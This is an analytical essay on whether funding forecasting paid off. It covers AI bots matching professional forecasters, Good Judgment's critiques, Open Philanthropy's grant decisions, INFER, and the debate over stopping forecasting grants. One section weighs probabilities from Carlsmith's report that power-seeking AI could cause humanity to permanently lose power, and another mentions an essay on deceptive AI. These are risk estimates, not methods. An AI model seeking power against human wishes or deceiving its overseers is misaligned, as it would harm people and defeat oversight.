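Metaculus compares AI systems with people who answer the same questions at about the same time. Developers enter bots, programs that forecast without human help, to compete for $175,000 in prizes a year, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. Metaculus recruits professional forecasters ("Pros") from the most accurate people on its site.

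The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each one and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their scores on the other 198 questions, so luck on the 99 comparison questions could not get a bot onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median.

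The "head-to-head" score for a question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 70%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or −15.4. A score of zero means the bots and the Pros were equally accurate. The first five results below come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the last is from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

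| Round | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero (*p* = 0.94) |

In spring 2025, the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, on a geometric average. In spring 2026, they gave it about 1% less. The spring 2026 interval is narrow enough to rule out a large difference in either direction on questions of this kind, so it is better evidence of nearly equal accuracy than ForecastBench's *p*-values are.

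The first four rounds had shown no clear improvement, even though the underlying models were getting better. Part of the later jump probably came from the software that developers build around the models. A bot that Metaculus had made from one model and a simple prompt won the bot tournament in early 2025, but the best bot of that type came 18th in spring 2026.

Individual people kept an advantage over the bots for longer than the team scores suggest. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in the summer four did. In the summer, a team of the ten best bots almost matched the Pros, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weaker bots moved the median away from the better forecasts.

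Bots have also done well against a wider field. On 20 August, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and bots, and bots held five of the top ten places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) considers language models close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, he had written that they could not compete. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.

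### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters to governments, companies and non-profits, so it has a commercial reason to play down AI forecasting. Its criticisms still deserve an answer because several are based on FRI's own documents.

The first concerned the fifth wave of LEAP, in which FRI asked the panel when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In its February 2026 summary, FRI called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress". Good Judgment objected that many of those who gave early dates also thought beating the benchmark would mean little. These forecasters had pointed to the old baseline, the large number of questions about data series, and the many AI entries, one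 of which would eventually succeed by luck. FRI's full report included such doubts, but its blog post did not explain them.

This objection is partly right. Someone can expect AI to pass a test soon because the test is easy, and "automated forecasting progress" sounds much broader than a score on one benchmark. But FRI acknowledged the disagreement in the same passage of its post, which said that the significance of the achievement "is debated". Not all superforecasters considered the test easy, either. Good Judgment quotes one who expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI. FRI judged parity likely only five months later, so even the most "bullish" group may have been too cautious about the dates.

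*Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the July announcement, makes a stronger case. The superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project had found that teamwork and frequent updating were associated with better accuracy. An average of about eight people answered each question, while Good Judgment normally uses at least 16. ForecastBench therefore compares AI with superforecasters who were working below their best. Some of its market questions also resemble dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

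The comparison is also biased in the other direction. A reader of the forum version of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post, *How well can large language models predict the future*, pointed out that it compares a single model with the median of a group, which usually beats most of the group's members. That complaint was fair for GPT-4.5 but less so for systems like Cassi's that combine several models.

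FutureEval avoids the most serious of these problems, because its Pros are current, can talk to each other and face a team of bots. In July, Good Judgment cited the Pros' lead "by a large margin" as evidence that people were still ahead. The Pros have since lost that lead in the 2026 rounds, so ForecastBench's old baseline is unlikely to be the only reason AI appears to have caught up. However, FutureEval does not test superforecasters who revise their forecasts over months, and Good Judgment may be right that they would still win.

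Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices, while superforecasters did better than both in September 2025. The test covers only one subject, and the sample is small because the Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year.

### Parity and long-run risk

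Both benchmarks mainly measure accuracy over weeks or months. ForecastBench includes ten-year questions, but the first of them will not resolve until 2034. Like superforecasters, AI systems therefore have a good record on near events and none on the year 2100. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had no detectable relationship with beliefs about existential risk. Matching superforecasters on oil prices and elections gives no reason to trust an AI system's estimate of extinction risk over the AI experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%. The AI system's estimate may not be independent of those two figures, which were probably in its training data.

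Matching superforecasters is a low standard for forecasting AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI forecasters seem to underestimate it too. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof in September.

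Policy questions also need conditional forecasts, and AI has been weaker at these. Alexander reports that FRI tested this in about late 2025 and found that models at the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters at this in November 2026, and expected a better measurement within a few months. FRI is also using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes. This gives them a correct answer to a causal question, which is almost never available in the real world.

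If AI becomes good at conditional forecasts, it could extend FRI's work on the causes of disagreement. In the conditional-trees study, superforecasters estimated extinction risk under all 16 combinations of answers to four questions. Ten questions would have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but not for an AI system. The system's forecasts would show which events most affect its estimate of the risk, but nobody could yet check whether that estimate was right.

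## Effects on the funder's own decisions

Open Philanthropy paid for forecasts partly to improve its own grantmaking. The forecasts affected its grantmaking if, without them, it would have made different decisions about which grants to make, how large they should be or how to design them. Changing an employee's mind is a step towards this but is not enough by itself. Good evidence would identify a specific decision, show that the forecasts contributed to it, and give some reason to think that other influences would not have led to the same result. The strongest candidate is a 2023 call for harder tests of AI. There is evidence that the forecasts contributed to this call, but only weak evidence that it would not have happened without them.

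### Forecasts by the funder's own staff

Open Philanthropy was making its own forecasts before it paid for any about AI. Muehlhauser (2016) wrote in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that its grant decisions depended "crucially" on uncertain, subjective judgments. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, staff began recording the probabilities behind their decisions in early 2016 so they could check them later. The 50% forecast attached to Tetlock's first grant dates from that year.

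An employee who investigates a grant writes an internal case for it, which has an optional section for predictions. For example, one investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Another gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. The investigator marks each prediction true or false later, often when the grant comes up for renewal.

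Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 of these predictions. By March 2022, 1,345 had come due and staff had marked 743 of them true or false. Their average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project scored about 0.21, though on different questions.

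Calibration was fairly good, except at the top of the scale. Only slightly more than half of the events that staff rated more than 90% likely came true, but there were just eight of them. Staff were weaker at discrimination, meaning telling apart events that would happen and events that wouldn't. A Brier score equals the unpredictability of the outcomes, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for discrimination. About half of the predictions came true, so the first term is 0.25. Prieto puts the credit at 0.037, which leaves a calibration penalty of only about 0.004. Perfect calibration would therefore have improved the score to about 0.213, while perfect discrimination would have brought it close to zero.

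Muehlhauser's explanation was that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but need to do research to discriminate well between events that will and won't happen. Staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto was unsure whether more effort would be worthwhile, because investigators had other work to do.

The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and may have scored ambiguous cases in their own favor. The unscored predictions were not a random sample. Long-range predictions were about as accurate as short-range ones, but staff chose their own questions and may have avoided distant events that looked hard to predict. Only 13% of the predictions were about events four or more years away, so the record provides no evidence about forecasts for 2070 or 2100.

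The study measured how accurate the forecasts were, but not whether anyone used them. It did not compare grants with and without predictions. When a reader asked how the forecasts affected grant decisions, Prieto replied that he was not sure but thought decision-makers treated them as one piece of evidence.

### The call for harder AI benchmarks

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks to test AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. It granted $25 million through the call. In a comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, FRI's chief executive wrote that the XPT had "partially inspired" the call. XPT participants had expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their forecasts of the scores did not explain why they disagreed about AI's impact. The chief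 executive said FRI had been told that these results played a role in the launch.

The call's text supports the second part of this account better than the first. Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks could not settle whether AI agents would soon outperform professionals, and that debate rarely brought the two sides together. It gave the example of the XPT, whose participants had broadly agreed about how quickly benchmark scores would rise. It also cited the tournament and FRI's then-unpublished adversarial collaboration as preliminary evidence that harder and more realistic tests could change people's minds.

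The same idea shaped the kind of project Open Philanthropy wanted. It sought benchmarks on which a high score should make a sceptic more open to the possibility of near-term catastrophe and a low score should reassure someone who was worried. This is very close to FRI's definition of a crux. The call favoured tasks from real professions, with the hardest tasks taking a specialist at least a few hours. It excluded tests in which a chatbot only answers questions, such as MATH and MMLU.

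But Open Philanthropy had other reasons for the call. GPT-4 had surprised many people that year, other researchers had criticised existing benchmarks, and staff had talked informally with AI researchers who expected very capable agents within years. METR and Anthropic had already designed tests of the kind Open Philanthropy wanted. Ajeya Cotra, who oversaw grants for research on AI risk, drafted most of the text, and 13 outsiders, including FRI's Ezra Karger, commented on a draft.

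Open Philanthropy would therefore probably have paid for harder benchmarks without the XPT, though perhaps with less emphasis on changing sceptics' minds. The tournament contributed to a $25 million decision, but the share of that money that depended on it could be close to zero. FRI has an interest in claiming credit, but the citations in the call date from 2023, well before FRI had to defend its funding in public. They are good evidence that the XPT influenced the argument for the call and weaker evidence that it influenced the call's design.

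Any influence may have lasted beyond the first round. In February 2025 the funder opened another call for proposals, which Coefficient Giving presents as a successor to the first. It again asked for benchmarks for AI agents, this time focused on global catastrophic risks, and also asked for research on how to evaluate AI and on outside evaluators' access to models.

A smaller call for other research on the effects of language models accompanied the 2023 call. According to Coefficient Giving, the smaller call cited the XPT as a model for eliciting expert forecasts and especially requested conditional forecasts, such as what would happen if AI reached a certain benchmark score. It led to $2 million in grants, including one for an expert panel on AI's capabilities and economic effects. The tournament's influence is easier to see here, but the result was more forecasting, which does not show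 that forecasts changed what the funder did about AI.

### Commissioned research

FRI's chief executive also wrote that FRI had completed research commissioned "to directly inform grantmaking at Coefficient Giving". The comment does not identify the grants or indicate whether the research changed any of them. The commission shows that someone at the funder wanted answers to particular questions, which makes an effect more likely than for a public report that staff might never read. However, this account comes from the organisation that did the work.

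An example from outside AI shows how such research could affect funding decisions. Another commenter on the same essay thought that work by Open Philanthropy and others on the difficulty of producing cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, had "plausibly" improved the allocation of millions of dollars. Donors who became more pessimistic about cultivated meat had a good alternative in campaigns to get hens out of cages. A third commenter doubted that the research had moved people in the right direction. Even if it did improve the allocation, it was useful because it compared two ways of pursuing the same goal, and estimates of the chance of extinction from AI do not compare grants in this way.

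### The review of Carlsmith's report

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report estimating a 5% chance that AI systems seeking power against human wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He reached this figure by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review the argument and give their own probabilities. The FTX Future Fund started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed.

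At least 18 superforecasters took part, judging by the numbering of the individual reviews, and at least ten of them counted as AI experts. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others joined them, and updated their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the final medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*:

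| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
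| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. But they thought humanity was much less likely to lose power if those premises held. Their figures imply a 1.25% chance of that, compared with 26% on Carlsmith's. Like the sceptics in FRI's studies, they seem to have expected people to contain the damage.

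The last premise is partly ethical, since it depends on how bad it would be for AI to replace humanity as the dominant power. Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to forecasters on that question. Without that premise, his estimate is 5.4% and the superforecasters' is 0.5%, so most of the disagreement remains.

Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole argument. One possible reason is that people estimating a long chain of events step by step don't fully imagine that all the earlier steps have happened, which makes the product too low. The product of the medians can also differ from the median of each person's product. Asked additional questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from uncontrolled AGI by 2200. Their risk estimates depended heavily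 on the question and the deadline.

Carlsmith lowered his confidence in his own estimate somewhat, but did not move far towards the superforecasters' estimates. He had not found most of the written arguments persuasive, was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-term questions, and had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He also acknowledged that their lower numbers had to make him at least a little less worried if higher ones would have made him more worried. He thought their advantage might lie in how they weigh considerations, which written arguments do not necessarily show.

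Carlsmith updated partly because superforecasters in the XPT had also given low estimates after, in his words, engaging "in some depth with the arguments". A participant in the tournament replied that most of the superforecasters had not done so, and that the participant's own group had hardly argued at all. If so, the tournament adds less evidence to the Good Judgment reviews than Carlsmith assumed. Eli, the forecaster who had criticised the Metaculus tournament, thought the review of Carlsmith's report had not been very useful either, but that better reviews might be, as he explained in the discussion of Tereick's announcement.

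This is good evidence of a small effect on one researcher's beliefs. Carlsmith's views mattered more to the funder than most people's. Open Philanthropy (2023) said his report was among the published research that broadly represented the views of the staff who judged its AI Worldviews Contest. But neither he nor Open Philanthropy has linked the review to a change in any grant.

### XPT forecasts in a model of AI timelines

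Forecasts could also reach a funder's decisions indirectly, by changing the inputs to a model. In May 2023 Epoch AI released an interactive model that estimates how much computing it would take to train transformative AI and when developers could afford it. Hadshar, working with FRI, replaced some of Epoch's inputs with the XPT's forecasts of spending on the largest AI experiment and of progress in algorithms:

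| Inputs | Median arrival | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's defaults | 2036 | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| XPT experts | 2052 | 49% | 65% | 74% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2065 | 38% | 53% | 66% |

Spending growth made the most difference, closely followed by algorithms. At 11% a year, the top of the superforecasters' range, their $35 million experiment would cost about $99 million after ten years. At 34% a year, the bottom of Epoch's range, a $60 million experiment would cost about $1.1 billion. The superforecasters expected algorithms to become 23% to 58% more efficient each year, while Epoch's range was 62% to almost 350%.

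There is no public sign that Open Philanthropy moved its timelines later as a result. In the benchmark call that November, it took seriously a prediction that AI agents would outperform professionals at virtually all tasks by some point between 2028 and 2043. It also described the opposing view, but was preparing for the possibility that the faster prediction was right.

The funder had good reasons not to adopt the later dates. XPT participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, and Epoch had used newer research. The superforecasters also did not believe the model's output from their own inputs. In FRI's survey after the tournament, they gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model gave 53% using their inputs. The experts gave 16%, while the model gave 65% using theirs. The survey defined transformative AI by explosive economic growth, which could come long after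 developers were able to train such a system, but a gap this large suggests that the forecasters rejected much of the model's reasoning. If the funder had adopted only the superforecasters' inputs, it would have ended up with a date that neither they nor Epoch had proposed.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

Open Philanthropy asked entrants to its 2023 contest, a smaller successor to the FTX Future Fund's prize, for arguments that would change its staff's minds. Entrants wrote about the chance of AGI by 2043, or the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control over AGI if it arrived by 2070. The anonymous judges came from the global health and long-term risk sides of the organisation. Their estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and about 5% to 50% on the second. Two-thirds of an entry's marks depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on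 how well it clarified the concepts.

The judges divided $225,000 among six essays. One winner argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and another put the chance of deceptive AI arising by default below 1%. When Schukraft announced the results, he warned that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning entries and that a different panel might reasonably have chosen others.

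Readers asked what had changed. Schukraft replied that Open Philanthropy had no single view on these questions, and that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". The winners were more sceptical about the risk, which was unsurprising because the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their views. Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's estimate or the shape of a judge's probability distribution, as described in the rules. One worried reader had taken the choice of winners to mean that Open Philanthropy was becoming less concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy did not publish the judges' estimates from before and after they read the entries, which would have addressed both readers' points.

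Open Philanthropy gave FRI a separate $75,000 prize, more than any essay received, for its write-up of the XPT, which Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". This is the only payment that clearly would not have been made without the tournament, but it rewarded FRI for challenging the funder's views, whether or not the funder changed them. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, supposing AGI by 2070. That was well below the judges' entire range for existential catastrophe, which is a broader outcome than extinction.

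### Low risk estimates and spending on AI safety

A commenter on Tereick's announcement wrote that superforecasters were far less worried about existential risk than most people in effective altruism, but that it seemed "very unlikely" that this had changed how the movement spent its money. Tereick replied that the XPT had certainly affected some people's beliefs, and through them how resources were allocated and which careers people chose, but gave no example of a grant. Coefficient Giving has since become, if anything, more ambitious. In early 2026 its chief executive wrote that accelerating progress in AI "only heightens the stakes" and that its largest donor was eager to give faster.

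A funder could accept the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI and still keep spending on AI safety. Suppose, for illustration, that $100 million would reduce that risk by a hundredth of its current size. With about 8 billion people alive, the superforecasters' estimate implies that the money would save 304,000 lives on average, at about $330 each. The AI experts' 3% estimate implies 2.4 million lives, at about $42 each. A funder willing to pay $1,000 to save a life would fund the work under either estimate. The superforecasters also gave AI the largest share of the XPT's hypothetical extra $10,000.

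The low estimates matter more for the size of the budget. If each doubling of spending removes the same share of the risk, the best budget is proportional to the risk. A funder that had relied entirely on the experts' 3% and then gave the superforecasters' 0.38% a weight of one-fifth would lower its estimate to 2.5% and cut its budget by about 17%. With equal weights, the budget would fall by 44%. So even modest trust in superforecasters should have noticeably reduced the budget, unless the funder had already allowed for their scepticism, as Carlsmith said he had.

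Growth in the funder's AI budget could also hide an effect of that size. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared in the months after the tournament and gave the funder reasons to spend more. If its AI budget grew by 50% but would have grown by 80% without the forecasts, they reduced spending by a sixth without any visible cut. Nothing published shows that this happened.

Open Philanthropy's own research had given it reason for caution about how much weight the superforecasters deserved. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to judge. Superforecasters also underestimated later results on AI benchmarks more than experts did, which strengthened the case for caution, but those results were not available in 2023.

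This defence also casts doubt on high estimates, because neither the AI experts in the XPT nor Open Philanthropy's staff had a track record on events decades away. A funder that sets aside the superforecasters' numbers for lack of a track record is relying on its own judgment of the arguments, which it could have done without paying for the numbers. Forecasts are worth paying for only if some possible answer would change what the funder does. Open Philanthropy could have shown that its decisions depended on the forecasts by writing down beforehand how it would respond to a median of 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Carlsmith acknowledged that he had not forecast the reviewers' answers, which made it harder to work out how much they should change his mind.

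## Effects on governments and AI companies, and the dispute over funding

Open Philanthropy's largest effort to bring forecasts to governments was INFER, a crowd-forecasting platform for US policymakers. Open Philanthropy gave about $11.4 million in total to the original version at the University of Maryland's ARLIS laboratory and its successor at RAND. INFER left a public record of its questions and forecasters. FRI says it has worked more directly with officials and AI companies, but most of that work is confidential.

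### INFER's questions and readers

INFER grew out of Foretell, a forecasting site run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Foretell's organisers knew that officials cared about questions too broad for a crowd to forecast, such as how the rivalry between the United States and China would develop. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes how the organisers wrote several scenarios and chose measurable signs of each for the site's 1,000 members to forecast, such as the level of US–China trade and the size of the Defense Department's AI grants.

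Russell (2022) announced in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* that INFER had absorbed Foretell. Adam Russell, then chief scientist at ARLIS, led INFER. According to Maryland Today, the program was meant to give federal agencies forecasts about US competitiveness in technology, especially AI, and to study how to get good answers from a large group with little training in the subject.

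INFER listed the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the State Department among the organisations it supported. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) describes workshops in which experts from inside and outside government broke a broad issue, such as Iran's nuclear capability, into events that a crowd could forecast. Analysts then received regular reports of the crowd's forecasts, with summaries of its reasoning. But INFER did not name any analyst who changed an assessment or official who changed a decision.

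The clearest record of officials engaging with INFER's AI questions comes from the Phoenix Challenge, a seminar funded by the Defense Department. INFER put the same questions about AI, the media and misinformation to its crowd and to the seminar's attendees. The two groups differed strikingly on the immediate risks, which led to further discussion at the event. INFER also worked with Google the same year. That partnership ended with a meeting where forecasters compared methods, and INFER reported no effect on Google's policies.

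Most of the identified users of forecasts at RAND were its own researchers. In its 2024 review, the RAND Forecasting Initiative listed teams working on Russian disinformation in Germany, African security, and China's ability to make lithography tools, the machines that print circuits on chips. It also mentioned one unnamed government "stakeholder" who had asked about crises around the world. Most of the uses it described were still plans. For example, the lithography team expected the forecasts to inform policy proposals, and the Africa team planned to use them in published commentaries.

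RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* is the closest thing to an outside test of the platform. It compares the crowd with a Delphi panel, in which experts answer questions in rounds and revise their views after seeing one another's reasoning. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), the two groups identified similar factors and the Delphi panel was slightly more accurate. The comparison covers one narrow subject, so it is weak evidence of which method is better in general. It also tests accuracy, and accurate forecasts may have no effect on policy.

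In May 2025, RAND still hoped to make the initiative the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND 2025), but it has since closed the initiative. The archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 questions, of which 298 were scored. The two grants come to about $38,000 per scored question. This figure is rough because the first grant paid for two platforms and the archive may include questions from Foretell. RAND kept the accuracy rankings and the history of each crowd forecast, but the archive has no record of who used them.

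### Obstacles inside government

*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022), which Open Philanthropy funded, had warned about this problem as INFER was starting. It gave three reasons why earlier US forecasting programmes had stalled. Some had advanced the science without a clear user in mind. Officials also found it harder to see the benefit of a forecasting method than of a new weapon. And many programmes never moved from research into routine use, a gap that defence officials call the "valley of death".

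The researchers also interviewed 25 policy experts and former analysts. Most preferred percentages to phrases such as "moderately likely", which they took to mean anything from about 50% to 75%. They wanted forecasts to appear in documents that officials already read, such as the President's Daily Brief, and thought analysts who disagreed with the crowd should explain why. These interviews are useful for designing a platform but weak evidence of demand, because interviewees can say a forecast would be helpful without committing to use it.

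INFER's workshops addressed the first problem by involving users from the start, but INFER probably did not overcome the third. The National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range assessments for the US government, announced in 2021 that it would launch a crowd-forecasting platform, and INFER hoped to expand to classified networks. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* later urged an incoming administration to have the intelligence agencies "resume" their work on crowd forecasting, which suggests that it had lapsed. In May 2026, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro were still explaining to analysts, in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, how forecasting could complement their existing methods.

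Ciocca and colleagues regard Cosmic Bazaar, the UK government's own forecasting platform, as a success. INFER shared questions with it on AI and other subjects. Cosmic Bazaar shows that governments can adopt crowd forecasting, but it is not evidence that philanthropic grants caused them to.

### Citations in policy reports

Several reports written for policymakers have used FRI's research. In the RAND Europe report *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used the XPT as one of five sources of expert forecasts about when AGI would arrive. They noted that its superforecasters gave much later dates than the other groups and had answered before some of the latest progress. The report concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and urged the president of the European Commission to order a study of how Europe should prepare. The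 XPT's later dates suggested less urgency, so they are unlikely to have led to this recommendation.

A second RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), cites both LEAP and the XPT. It uses LEAP to show that experts expect AI to have large effects but disagree widely, for example about whether it will help solve a Millennium Prize problem.

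Sarma and colleagues are more sceptical about the XPT, arguing that superforecasters' skill may not carry over to unprecedented events. They cite the months of discussion that failed to settle the superforecasters' disagreement with experts. The disagreement alone doesn't establish this, since the superforecasters could have been right. FRI later found that short-run accuracy was unrelated to beliefs about existential risk, which is better evidence for the same caution.

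These citations are also weaker evidence of influence than they might seem. Language models drafted most of the second report, with people directing, checking and revising the text, so a citation in it may not mean that a RAND researcher relied on the forecasts. The second report also cites the first as an independent assessment that reached a similar conclusion, but both reviewed much of the same evidence, so counting citations would count that evidence twice.

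The report's advice supports FRI's methods more than its numerical forecasts. Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers have underused forecasts, partly because they cannot tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular action would change it. They recommend conditional questions about different investments or diplomatic strategies. They also advise governments to prepare for plausible and serious scenarios without waiting for experts to agree on the probabilities, as defence planners already do. A government that followed this advice would need forecasts to identify scenarios worth preparing for, but would have less use for precise probabilities.

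The most prominent citation of this work is probably in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with input from specialists in more than 30 countries. The 2026 edition draws on new research by FRI and the OECD for its scenarios and forecasts, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. Its contributors include an R. Hadshar, probably the Rose Hadshar who wrote up the XPT's AI results with FRI (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*. It can bring forecasts to the attention of many governments, but a citation in it doesn't show what any government did as a result.

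FRI's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, also says that FRI's research features prominently in the AI Index, Stanford HAI's yearly collection of statistics, whose latest edition is the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*. That would be further evidence that researchers find FRI's data useful, though the Index is a reference work and its readers decide what to do with it.

### FRI's confidential work

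Rosenberg made much stronger claims in a 2026 reply to a critic of forecasting grants. He wrote that FRI had informed leading AI companies' decisions about their scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company needs before it develops or releases more capable models. He also said FRI had advised senior US national-security officials and informed research at American and British government agencies. According to Rosenberg, senior national-security officials had taken an interest in ForecastBench because it suggested that AI might soon match the best human forecasters.

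He said he could not share most of the details. Some of the contacts he named were presentations to and continuing conversations with government bodies, including the Congressional Budget Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British government's science department. A presentation gives an agency a chance to use a forecast, but many agencies hear presentations they never act on.

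The claim about AI companies is plausible. A company writing a scaling policy needs to know how much a new ability would raise the risk of an epidemic and how much each safeguard would lower it, and FRI asked almost exactly those questions in its biological study. Companies also have good reasons to keep security advice private. But outsiders cannot tell whether the forecasts changed a policy, supported one already chosen, or were one of many documents the company considered.

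FRI shares its confidential case studies with its funders and lets them judge the results, so Coefficient Giving may know much more than the public does. Its decisions do not clearly show whether it judged the results favorably, because it increased FRI's funding about a year before closing its Forecasting Fund.

### The argument for stopping

Rosenberg was replying to Marcus Abramovitch, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and had made money on real prediction markets. Abramovitch pointed out that his own status would rise if people found forecasting useful. He nevertheless thought the effective altruism movement should stop funding it, for these reasons:

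1. The movement has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting.
2. That is enough money, over enough time, to have produced visible results.
3. There are hardly any.
4. Funders who accept many failures in the hope of a few huge successes, an approach called "hits-based giving", must stop when the successes do not come.

Published funding adds up to less than $100 million. Open Philanthropy's forecasting total, its forecasting grants from the AI-risk budget and the known grants from smaller funders come to about $57 million, or about $62 million including the AI Futures Project and AI Impacts. Investments and unpublished grants could account for some of the difference. The lower figure only slightly weakens the argument, because $57 million is still enough to expect some results.

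Abramovitch compared forecasting with campaigns that had freed hundreds of millions of hens from cages and a malaria charity credited with saving about 200,000 lives. An employee of Founders Pledge, speaking personally, replied that forecasting had not had enough time to prove its value. That is a reasonable defence of FRI, which was a little over three years old, but it is less convincing for the platforms, because Metaculus had received grants since 2019 and INFER and its successor had already ended.

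The third premise is too strong if it means that forecasts have changed nothing. The XPT contributed to Open Philanthropy's $25 million call for harder AI benchmarks, though Open Philanthropy would probably have issued the call anyway. Abramovitch later accepted that "useless" would be a stretch and said he thought forecasting was overrated. The premise is easier to defend if it refers only to important decisions that outsiders can check and that would have gone differently without the forecasts. Neither INFER's published record nor Rosenberg's reply gives an example of such a decision.

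The lack of public successes is weaker evidence against forecasting if successes are likely to be kept confidential. Suppose a funder initially gave forecasting a 20% chance of becoming a great success, and thought a success would have a 50% chance of being public by now. Seeing no public success should lower the estimate to 11%. If confidentiality reduced the chance of a success being public to 20%, the estimate should fall only to 17%. A funder should stop if the remaining chance of success is worth less than what other grants would achieve. Hits-based giving does not by itself determine when that is the case.

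A forecaster at the Swift Centre instead attributed the poor results to funders putting too much into large platforms and too little into small experiments in how institutions make decisions. Abramovitch called this a bit of a cop-out. Even if the explanation is right, it supports changing how forecasting is funded rather than renewing the same grants.

Rosenberg agreed with many of the criticisms. He was disappointed by how often experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, and said it would be more useful to identify people whom decision-makers should trust. He thought forecasts worked best alongside detailed research explaining the arguments, but such research often did not exist. FRI also had trouble matching its conditional questions to what decision-makers needed. He wrote that the impact to date was far from what he had long hoped for, and that he was unsure whether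 it would be large enough in future. Because his organisation depends on these grants, his admissions of weakness are more persuasive than his claims of success, which cannot be verified.

### Whether users would pay

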